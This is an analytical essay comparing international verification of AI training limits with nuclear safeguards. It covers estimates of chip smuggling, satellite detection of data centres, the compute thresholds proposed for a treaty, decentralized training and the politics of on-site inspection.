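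Chips also have no sharp threshold below which they are useless, whereas no amount of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent can make a bomb. A developer without the best chips can use more of the older ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering. Huawei follows this strategy and plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 of its chips. The results so far are mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of the training of its next major model, V4. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cautions that this could mean only the lighter stages that follow the main run.

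In one respect, chips are easier to control than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so plutonium made in the 1960s is still usable. Chips break down or become uneconomic within several years, so a country's compute would shrink if it lost its supply of new chips.

### How many chips have leaked

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute.

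Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It began with indictments and press investigations that describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate sales channels. It reduced that total to allow for false or unproven allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each might sell, and got 700,000. The two figures are close, but both rest on guesses. The first assumes that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

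Chip accounting might work much like a nuclear safeguards audit, which compares records with the material on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China. Trade records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

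The nuclear record is much better on this point. Since the early 1990s, authorities have caught smugglers with weapons-usable uranium or plutonium about twenty times, usually with a few grams. The larger leaks were of know-how and equipment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Smuggling under export controls is a poor guide to smuggling under a treaty. China never agreed to the American ban, and selling the banned chips is legal there. If both governments had accepted a cap, the Chinese authorities would be obliged to shut the dealers down, and open dealing would be evidence of a violation. The estimates do show that nobody currently tracks chips well enough to support a treaty.

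Users also don't need to have the chips in their own country. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. There is no real counterpart in nuclear safeguards, since a state that wants a bomb has to take possession of the material.

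Finally, a supplier must be willing to exclude a buyer. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that the company was restarting production of its older H200 chip for Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ASML's finance chief argues that tighter controls on DUV machines would only speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. He may be right, but ASML has an interest in selling to China, which will provide about a fifth of its sales this year, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

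### What the leaked chips could do

Whether 660,000 is a large number depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. For uranium, the corresponding measure is the IAEA's significant quantity. A rough equivalent for chips can be estimated from the largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists as known, which was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 7.9 × 10²¹ in six months, so completing a run of that size in six months would take about 63,000 H100s.

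| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Grok 4-sized runs possible in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 1 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 | 10 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 14 |
| Three million H200s | 3,000,000 | 47 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23,000,000 | 363 |

These are upper limits, because the smuggled chips belong to many different buyers and Huawei's software wastes more of its chips' capacity than Nvidia's does. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a leading run in late 2026 would be about ten times the size of Grok 4's, and all the smuggled chips together could complete one such run in six months.

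Even so, the table contains evidence for both sides of the argument about excludable inputs. China's own chip production is negligible compared with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects it to stay far behind until at least 2030. Export controls have therefore preserved a large American lead in total compute. But China still makes more than enough chips for a single large training run, so chip scarcity can slow a rival in a race without ensuring that the rival stays below a fixed threshold.

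### A stock that keeps growing

An agreement would have to cover the chips that already exist as well as new ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Nvidia's production alone should more than double that total within the year.

According to Epoch AI, the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, a treaty requiring manufacturers to register every new chip would cover 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold after one year and 84 per cent after two, even if inspectors never found an older chip. A similar register of new fissile material would miss most of the nuclear powers' stock, which dates from the Cold War, and some of the production records for that stock are poor.

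The unregistered chips would shrink as a share of all chips, but they could still do as many training runs as before. If the treaty also restricted chip production, their share would shrink more slowly.

The growth rate also affects how long a pause could last. Gan assumes a doubling every six months, but Epoch AI's figure corresponds to one every nine months, so the difficulty of policing a pause would grow more slowly than in Gan's model.

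### The same model from fewer chips

Physics fixes the size of a significant quantity of uranium, but the number of chips needed, 63,000 in the calculation above, falls as developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. They change the structure of the model, choose better data or adjust the training procedure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.

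If a run needs C₀ chips today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it needs

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the number of chips needed halves every 8 months, it falls from 63,000 to about 7,900 after two years and 1,000 after four. At the ends of the range, halving times of 5 and 14 months, the two-year figure would be 2,300 and 19,000 respectively. An inspector who could reliably find a hidden cluster of 60,000 chips might well miss one of 8,000.

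This rate is estimated from how well models predict text, and developers may not sustain it. Some improvements help only at large scale, so a small developer would not get their full benefit. But a compute threshold would need regular revision even at the slow end of the range, and Baker recommends building revisions into a treaty.

Chips also improve. On average, an Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has the computing power of nearly four H100s, and a Huawei chip has about 0.6 times that of one H100. An agreement that limited the number of chips would push each side towards more powerful ones, much as the superpowers responded to SALT's limits on launchers by putting several warheads on each missile. Counting total computing power would avoid this incentive.

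Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A developer can get better answers from a model by using more compute when it runs, letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics exam with one attempt each. It solved 83 per cent when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93 per cent when it made 1,000 attempts and a program picked the best. The model's weights were the same in all three cases, so a limit on training runs would have applied equally to each.

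A great deal of compute is available for this. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per fragment of text as training it, because only training requires calculating corrections to the model. The computation that trained a model on 20 trillion fragments could therefore produce 60 trillion fragments of output, if the chips ran equally efficiently. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

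This matters most for a halt, because a party that stopped all training could still get more out of its existing models by adding chips or using them better. A cap on training would allow the same gains, although it would at least limit how good the underlying models were. Advance warning is affected least, since a government that hears of a large run still learns something useful about its rival's plans.

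### Counting nuclear states

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them by the 1970s.

Many states have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. Sweden and Switzerland ended their programmes in the 1960s and 1970s. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to stop theirs. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Libya bought centrifuges from Khan's network and surrendered them in 2003. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their territory at independence and sent them to Russia. South Africa is the only state to have dismantled weapons it built itself.

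Lack of material doesn't explain most of these decisions. Sweden had uranium, reactors and good engineers. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make a bomb. That is several times the number of nuclear powers, and alliances, treaties and domestic politics account for much of the difference. Scarcity gave these influences time to work, because bomb programmes took years and other governments often discovered them. Baker notes that none of the secret programmes that early safeguards missed produced a weapon.

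### Counting AI developers

Only two countries, the United States and China, now train frontier models on any scale. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database to show that they account for nearly all the compute in frontier training. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models, and Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have the chips and staff to compete. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts six leading firms in China. That makes about eleven companies, of which perhaps three are at the very front.

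The hardware is more widely spread. Epoch AI's *AI chips* traces 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and the remaining 18 per cent to other countries. American cloud companies own some of the hardware in those other countries, but the governments there could seize it or insist on using it. These countries have less of the expertise, though experts can move. A lasting halt would need their governments' consent or some way of stopping them.

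The followers are also close behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, despite the shortage of chips. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and Britain took seven. A leader that unilaterally holds back from an AI project can therefore expect a rival to catch up within a year.

Fewer companies can afford to stay at the frontier, because training compute there grows fivefold a year, outpacing the savings from better algorithms, which are a little under threefold a year. But any fixed level of capability becomes affordable to more actors over time. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today. If the compute it needs halves every eight months, an equivalent model will cost about $60 million in two years and $8 million in four, before counting any fall in chip prices. A large company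 could afford the first sum, and many universities the last.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the agreement's aim. To slow a race between the leaders, the parties need to restrain the few actors who can reach the frontier. To keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading, they need to restrain everyone who can reach that level, and that number grows each year. A halt starts with the first aim but gradually takes on the second as well. Most followers never reach the frontier while it is moving, but once it stops, the cost of reaching it falls until dozens of states and companies can afford to. A halt would slow that fall somewhat, because the leading companies produce many of the new algorithms and would be doing less research, but the cost would keep falling unless the agreement also restricted research elsewhere.

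### Private firms in two countries

The American government ran the first nuclear programme and, until 1964, owned all the fissile material in the country. Private contractors operated many of the plants, but they could not have built a bomb for themselves. Companies have led the development of AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined more than 500 large systems and found that companies' share of the computing power had greatly increased, while the share held by governments and universities had fallen.

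This has some advantages for a treaty. Two governments could negotiate a cap between them, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles, and then impose it on their companies by law. They could also reach many developers through the firms that supply their computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Governments could therefore require cloud companies to report large training runs or refuse to host them. Commercial projects also leave much more evidence than secret weapons laboratories do. They produce invoices and contracts, and their employees may change jobs or report a violation.

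The disadvantage is that a government can promise only what it can make its companies do. Soviet and American leaders decided for themselves how many missiles to build. An American president who agreed to a cap on AI would need Congress or existing law to enforce it against firms with billions of dollars at stake and the means to lobby. China's government has more direct power over its companies, so American negotiators might worry more about whether Beijing wanted to enforce a cap than about whether it could. Each side would also have to decide how to treat a violation by a company acting alone. In Coe and Vaynman's model, any sign of arming ends the deal, but two governments with eleven companies between them would need a way to punish the company without ending the agreement.

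## How visible the facilities are

Two governments can punish a company for a forbidden training run only if they find out about it. Inspectors and company records can help, but each state decides how much of each to allow, so a rival can rely only on what it can see without that state's cooperation. If that is enough to detect violations, an agreement can work without inspectors, as SALT did.

### How small a bomb plant can be

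Some parts of a nuclear weapons programme are easy to notice. Reactors give off heat, and reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a gas that sensors can detect downwind. Uranium enrichment is much harder to see from a distance because it needs little space and power.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of sorting uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste:

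SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the plant needs about 6,060 kilograms of natural uranium and discards about 6,035. The formula then gives roughly 5,400 SWU, close to the 5,000 that analysts often use for one bomb a year.

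Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so such a plant would draw about 30 kilowatts on average. With less efficient machines it might need 100 kilowatts, which is still less than a large supermarket uses. It would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

### Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon

Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000, with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. Satellite images alone showed a large construction project, but not what it was for. Iran's second plant, Fordow, lay inside a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building another plant.

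IAEA inspectors discovered neither site. But Western intelligence agencies had been watching Fordow for some time, and neither plant had enriched any uranium when it became public. North Korea kept its enrichment plant secret for longer. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, in a building that satellites had photographed for years.

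The visual signs of nuclear weapons work are subtle, often deliberately hidden, and different at every facility, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute that has tested heat-sensing satellites on nuclear sites. Its analysts learned more when they combined thermal images with ordinary ones and public documents.

The IAEA has no satellites or spies of its own. Baker explains that it relies on governments to pass on what their intelligence agencies find, and then investigates the suspect site. He finds no known major failure of the strongest safeguards, which include the Additional Protocol. The two Iranian plants are not counterexamples, because Iran was not applying the protocol when either became known. But a state planning a secret plant has good reason to stay out of the protocol, so the lack of known failures partly reflects which states joined.

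### Uranium dust

An enrichment plant leaves one kind of evidence that is very hard to remove. When workers open the equipment, small amounts of uranium escape and settle as dust. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories pick out single particles, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure how much uranium-235 each contains. The IAEA adopted this technique, environmental sampling, in the 1990s after it had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

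In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for several months while it refurbished the building. When inspectors did take samples, they still found enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Twenty years later, inspectors at Fordow found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, though Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent.

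Somebody has to get into the building or very close to it to take samples, so sampling isn't really remote detection. Centrifuges run at low pressure, so a leak lets air in more than it lets uranium out. The Additional Protocol provides for sampling across wide areas, but the IAEA has never made this routine. Sampling works best once other evidence has suggested where to look.

The IAEA looks for such evidence by evaluating each state as a whole, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare what the state has reported with what inspectors have measured and with information from other sources, including other governments. Twice a day, a database collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and analysts check each entry by hand. A false declaration has to be consistent with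 all of this information to go undetected.

Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. The agency's database could be copied for AI almost immediately, because it uses public information and needs nobody's consent.

AI training leaves nothing like the dust that nuclear work leaves behind. It doesn't mark the chips, their owner can delete the records of what they computed, and the finished model is a file that may be in another country. An inspector who arrived a year after a forbidden training run might find only chips serving ordinary customers. Outsiders therefore have to detect the site itself or traces of the people, purchases and electricity it needed.

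### Data centres from above

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide because they need as much power as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. xAI's Colossus 2 follows New Carlisle at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is at 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

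Chips turn nearly all this electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers tell a data centre from a warehouse in satellite images by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by. Earlier images show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. The researchers also read building and air-quality permits, which can list every generator.

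Analysts can also estimate a data centre's size from its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. But the researchers once mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building that could not have held that much equipment. Data centres built to Amazon's standard design have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

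Epoch AI, a small research group, has used public sources to locate an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications, so they could presumably find more. But Epoch AI has advantages it wouldn't have in looking for a secret project. Companies announce their data centres, American local governments publish the permits, and most of the sites in the database are in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one layer of checking for AI agreements because the images don't depend on what companies choose to publish.

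Purchases can also reveal a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so its suppliers' records can expose it even if the chips were smuggled. Chip production records would narrow the search further.

### The size of a forbidden run

Whether any of this can enforce an agreement depends on how large a forbidden training run has to be. The number of chips it needs is

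chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ operations. A 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) at that limit would take about 32,000 chips, assuming each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, slightly less than in the earlier examples.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Networking and other equipment add somewhat more, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable figure. At that rate, the whole run needs about 45 megawatts.

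Published proposals set the limit at very different levels. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four that would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same calculation covers the whole range:

| Runs banned above (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
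| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre that size usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such a small building. At a tenth of that power it can use the same cooling equipment as many other commercial buildings, and at a hundredth it fits in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are more candidates to check. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other commercial customers that use similar amounts of power.

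Outsiders have a good chance of seeing a site that could break a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ in three months, but little chance of seeing one that could break a limit of 10²⁴. Even the smallest run in the table uses several times as much electricity as an enrichment plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. That helps with detection less than one might expect, because nobody found the enrichment plants through their electricity use.

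The 10-megawatt line is uncertain because it comes from one small open study, in which a program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Epoch AI, which searches for data centres, says that sites below 100 megawatts are already harder to find.

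A developer that spent a year on the 10²⁶ run instead of 90 days would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts of power, which is close to the limit of reliable detection. Newer chips would lower the power needed further because they do more computation for the same electricity.

Better algorithms also make training harder to see, because they reduce the computation it requires. If that requirement halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. An agreement that keeps lowering its threshold to match would eventually cover runs that satellites can't see.

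Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest limit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²². Three chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in 90 days. They argue that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They would locate the chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections, then keep them under watch, and they don't expect satellites to enforce the limit.

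Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are being used for. One with as much power as New Carlisle, if filled with H100s, could complete the 10²⁶ run in about four days and spend the rest of the year on permitted work. Only some form of on-site inspection or monitoring could show whether it had done the run.

### How large a hidden project could be

All these figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide an undeclared site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete the 10²⁶ run in a month.

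The number of AI chips that nobody can trace sets a rough upper limit on the hardware available to a hidden project. Epoch AI's records link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million with more work, which would leave something like a million untraced. If the parties also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

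The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a more detailed estimate for Plan A, its scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. The group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario. The group calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a lead large and lasting enough to dominate its rivals.

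In *Additional research for Plan A* and the discussion below it, the group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 per cent range, so 1.5 per cent is a pessimistic case. The median project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. Members of the group disagreed about the modelling and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

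A small share of the world's chips can still be a very large number. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents are at most 1.4 per cent of the total, the world must have more than 100 million, well above today's stock. If the hidden chips could all work together, they would finish a 10²⁶ run in two days. The reassuring estimate of a decade therefore applies to an agreement that lets the monitored projects keep a vast lead in compute, as Plan A does. Under a fixed cap or a halt, the same hidden chips would be a serious violation from the first week.

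A stock of that size would also be hard to hide. Running 1.5 million H100s takes about 2,100 megawatts, twice the power of New Carlisle, though newer chips would need less. Keeping every site below 10,000 H100-equivalents would require 150 sites, each with suppliers and staff who might reveal the project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and whistleblowers as a highly feasible way to add confidence that no such project exists.

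A project that needs a decade may not be able to stay secret that long. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year. The project then has an 11 per cent chance of staying undetected for ten years. A single 90-day run, facing the same annual risk, has a 95 per cent chance of finishing before it is discovered. Human sources are therefore much more likely to expose a long secret programme than one short violation.

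### Training spread over several sites

The calculation so far is for a single site containing all the chips. Developers prefer to keep the chips together because training needs very fast connections between them, but newer methods reduce the amount of data the sites must exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, and the waste tends to grow with the number of sites.

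Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each site in a decentralized run would still be too big to keep secret. This is convincing for the largest runs. One published design uses 23 data centres totalling 10,000 megawatts, an average of more than 400 megawatts each. The argument is much weaker for smaller runs. Splitting the 45-megawatt run evenly across five sites would bring each below 10 megawatts.

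Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees that frontier-scale sites can't be hidden, but calculates that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by spreading training across sites, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The calculation extrapolates a long way. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half the 10²⁴ limit, and most of the experiments used for the calculation were far smaller, so the result is more reliable for low thresholds than for 10²⁶.

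*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep scaling, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. It also says that nobody knows whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. The largest companies are still building bigger single sites, so they evidently see an advantage in concentration, but an agreement could give developers a reason to spread out.

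Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic a weak remedy and puts more trust in chip registers and whistleblowers. A training run spread across several sites wastes computation, so it needs more chips than a concentrated one, and a register covering most of the world's chips makes the extra chips harder to obtain. Each additional site also adds people who know about the run and could report it.

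## Checking what a facility is used for

A government can use satellite images and chip registers to find its rival's data centres. But a cap on training runs restricts how the chips inside are used, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden runs from permitted work without learning so much else that the rival shuts them out. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

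### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of these technologies and not others. Daley draws on a 2023 theory by Vaynman and Volpe that explains the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring does more damage when integration is high, because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement.

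A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour and takes a specialised shipyard to build. To judge how easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart, Vaynman and Volpe also consider where states deploy it and how fast they could convert a civilian version. They rate integration by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap it is to adopt. They sorted 24 technologies this way, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time.

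| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements on three, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements on many, with restricted inspections or none |
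| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | Almost none, and the one exception, on biological weapons, has no inspections |

Long-range rockets are a useful test because missiles and space launchers were hard to tell apart in the early 1960s but easy to tell apart by the early 1970s. By 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both when it proposed a missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and took off from a few well-known sites, while missiles stood in hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence easily told the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and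 the SALT negotiations succeeded.

Vaynman and Volpe seem to go too far in concluding that this had little to do with better satellites. The two changes came in the same years, and a silo is a useful distinguishing mark only to someone who can photograph it.

Satellites are a contrasting case, with better evidence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification, because American officials were confident that they could tell an orbiting bomb from a harmless satellite. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose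 too much about American space systems. Three rounds of talks failed, the last between 1987 and 1989. In those years the two governments were inspecting each other's missile bases under the INF Treaty, so bad relations can't fully explain the failure.

How much verification states accept also depends heavily on politics. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They credit the high scores to a balance between two powers that could each demand the same access, and they find that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapon. Daley notes that talks on inspections for biological weapons broke down partly over commercial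 confidentiality and export controls. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same two-party structure as the high-scoring treaties, but AI is more like biotechnology than missiles.

### Why nuclear inspections were bearable

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. In 1967 a senior American official argued that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant, but could not usually tell what went on inside without inspecting it. Today, outsiders can often find a data centre, but they too usually cannot tell what it is being used for without an inspection.

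States accepted nuclear inspections because the technology has few uses. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. During the NPT negotiations, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no security concern beyond that industry. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

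Inspectors in a data centre could learn much more because, as Daley points out, one cluster may handle commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone", the last row of the table, and expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable obstacles. They argue that the difference between a military AI system and a civilian one will probably be buried in its code, and that a government that shows its code may expose many other systems. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the harm is done.

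This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors, along with technologies that only improve other weapons, so they would have left out AI chips too. Including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger, since no treaty limits them. But as they explain, states had little to gain from limiting those technologies, and that isn't obviously true of AI.

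The forecast is also about telling military AI from civilian AI. A cap on training runs doesn't require this because it applies the same limit to both, so inspectors only need to know whether anyone has carried out a very large run. Training is easier to detect than military purpose because chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that operators can still serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model. This would deliberately create a physical difference between the two uses, like the one that arose on its own between missiles and space launchers.

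However, the difference may not last, because training a model on its own attempts at problems looks much like serving customers, and training spread over several sites can work with slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists classifying chip activity when the owner is trying to deceive as one of the core difficulties. A cap also does nothing about integration, because the chips would still be running the same sensitive work when the inspectors arrived.

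### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker compares the two verification problems directly and finds three differences that make AI harder:

- Governments negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the bomb could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when he wrote in 2023.
- AI has no counterpart to the uranium particles that give away an enrichment plant.
- Inspectors may have to judge compliance from limited access to code, chips or models, and nuclear arms control offers no precedent for that.

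On the other side, he counts the concentrated chip supply chain. He leaves open whether the inspections needed would be affordable and how much sensitive information they would expose.

Baker is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He concludes from the records of nuclear negotiations that the objections most likely to return for AI concern secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and he looks for a nuclear case at least as hard as each. On secrecy, the superpowers gave each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid their shape, and the IAEA put cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs. On cost, Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would disrupt business no more, or not much more, than nuclear safeguards do. On precedent, safeguards began with research reactors,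 spread to all declared nuclear facilities, and covered undeclared ones only after the discoveries in Iraq. A limited inspection system for AI could grow in the same way.

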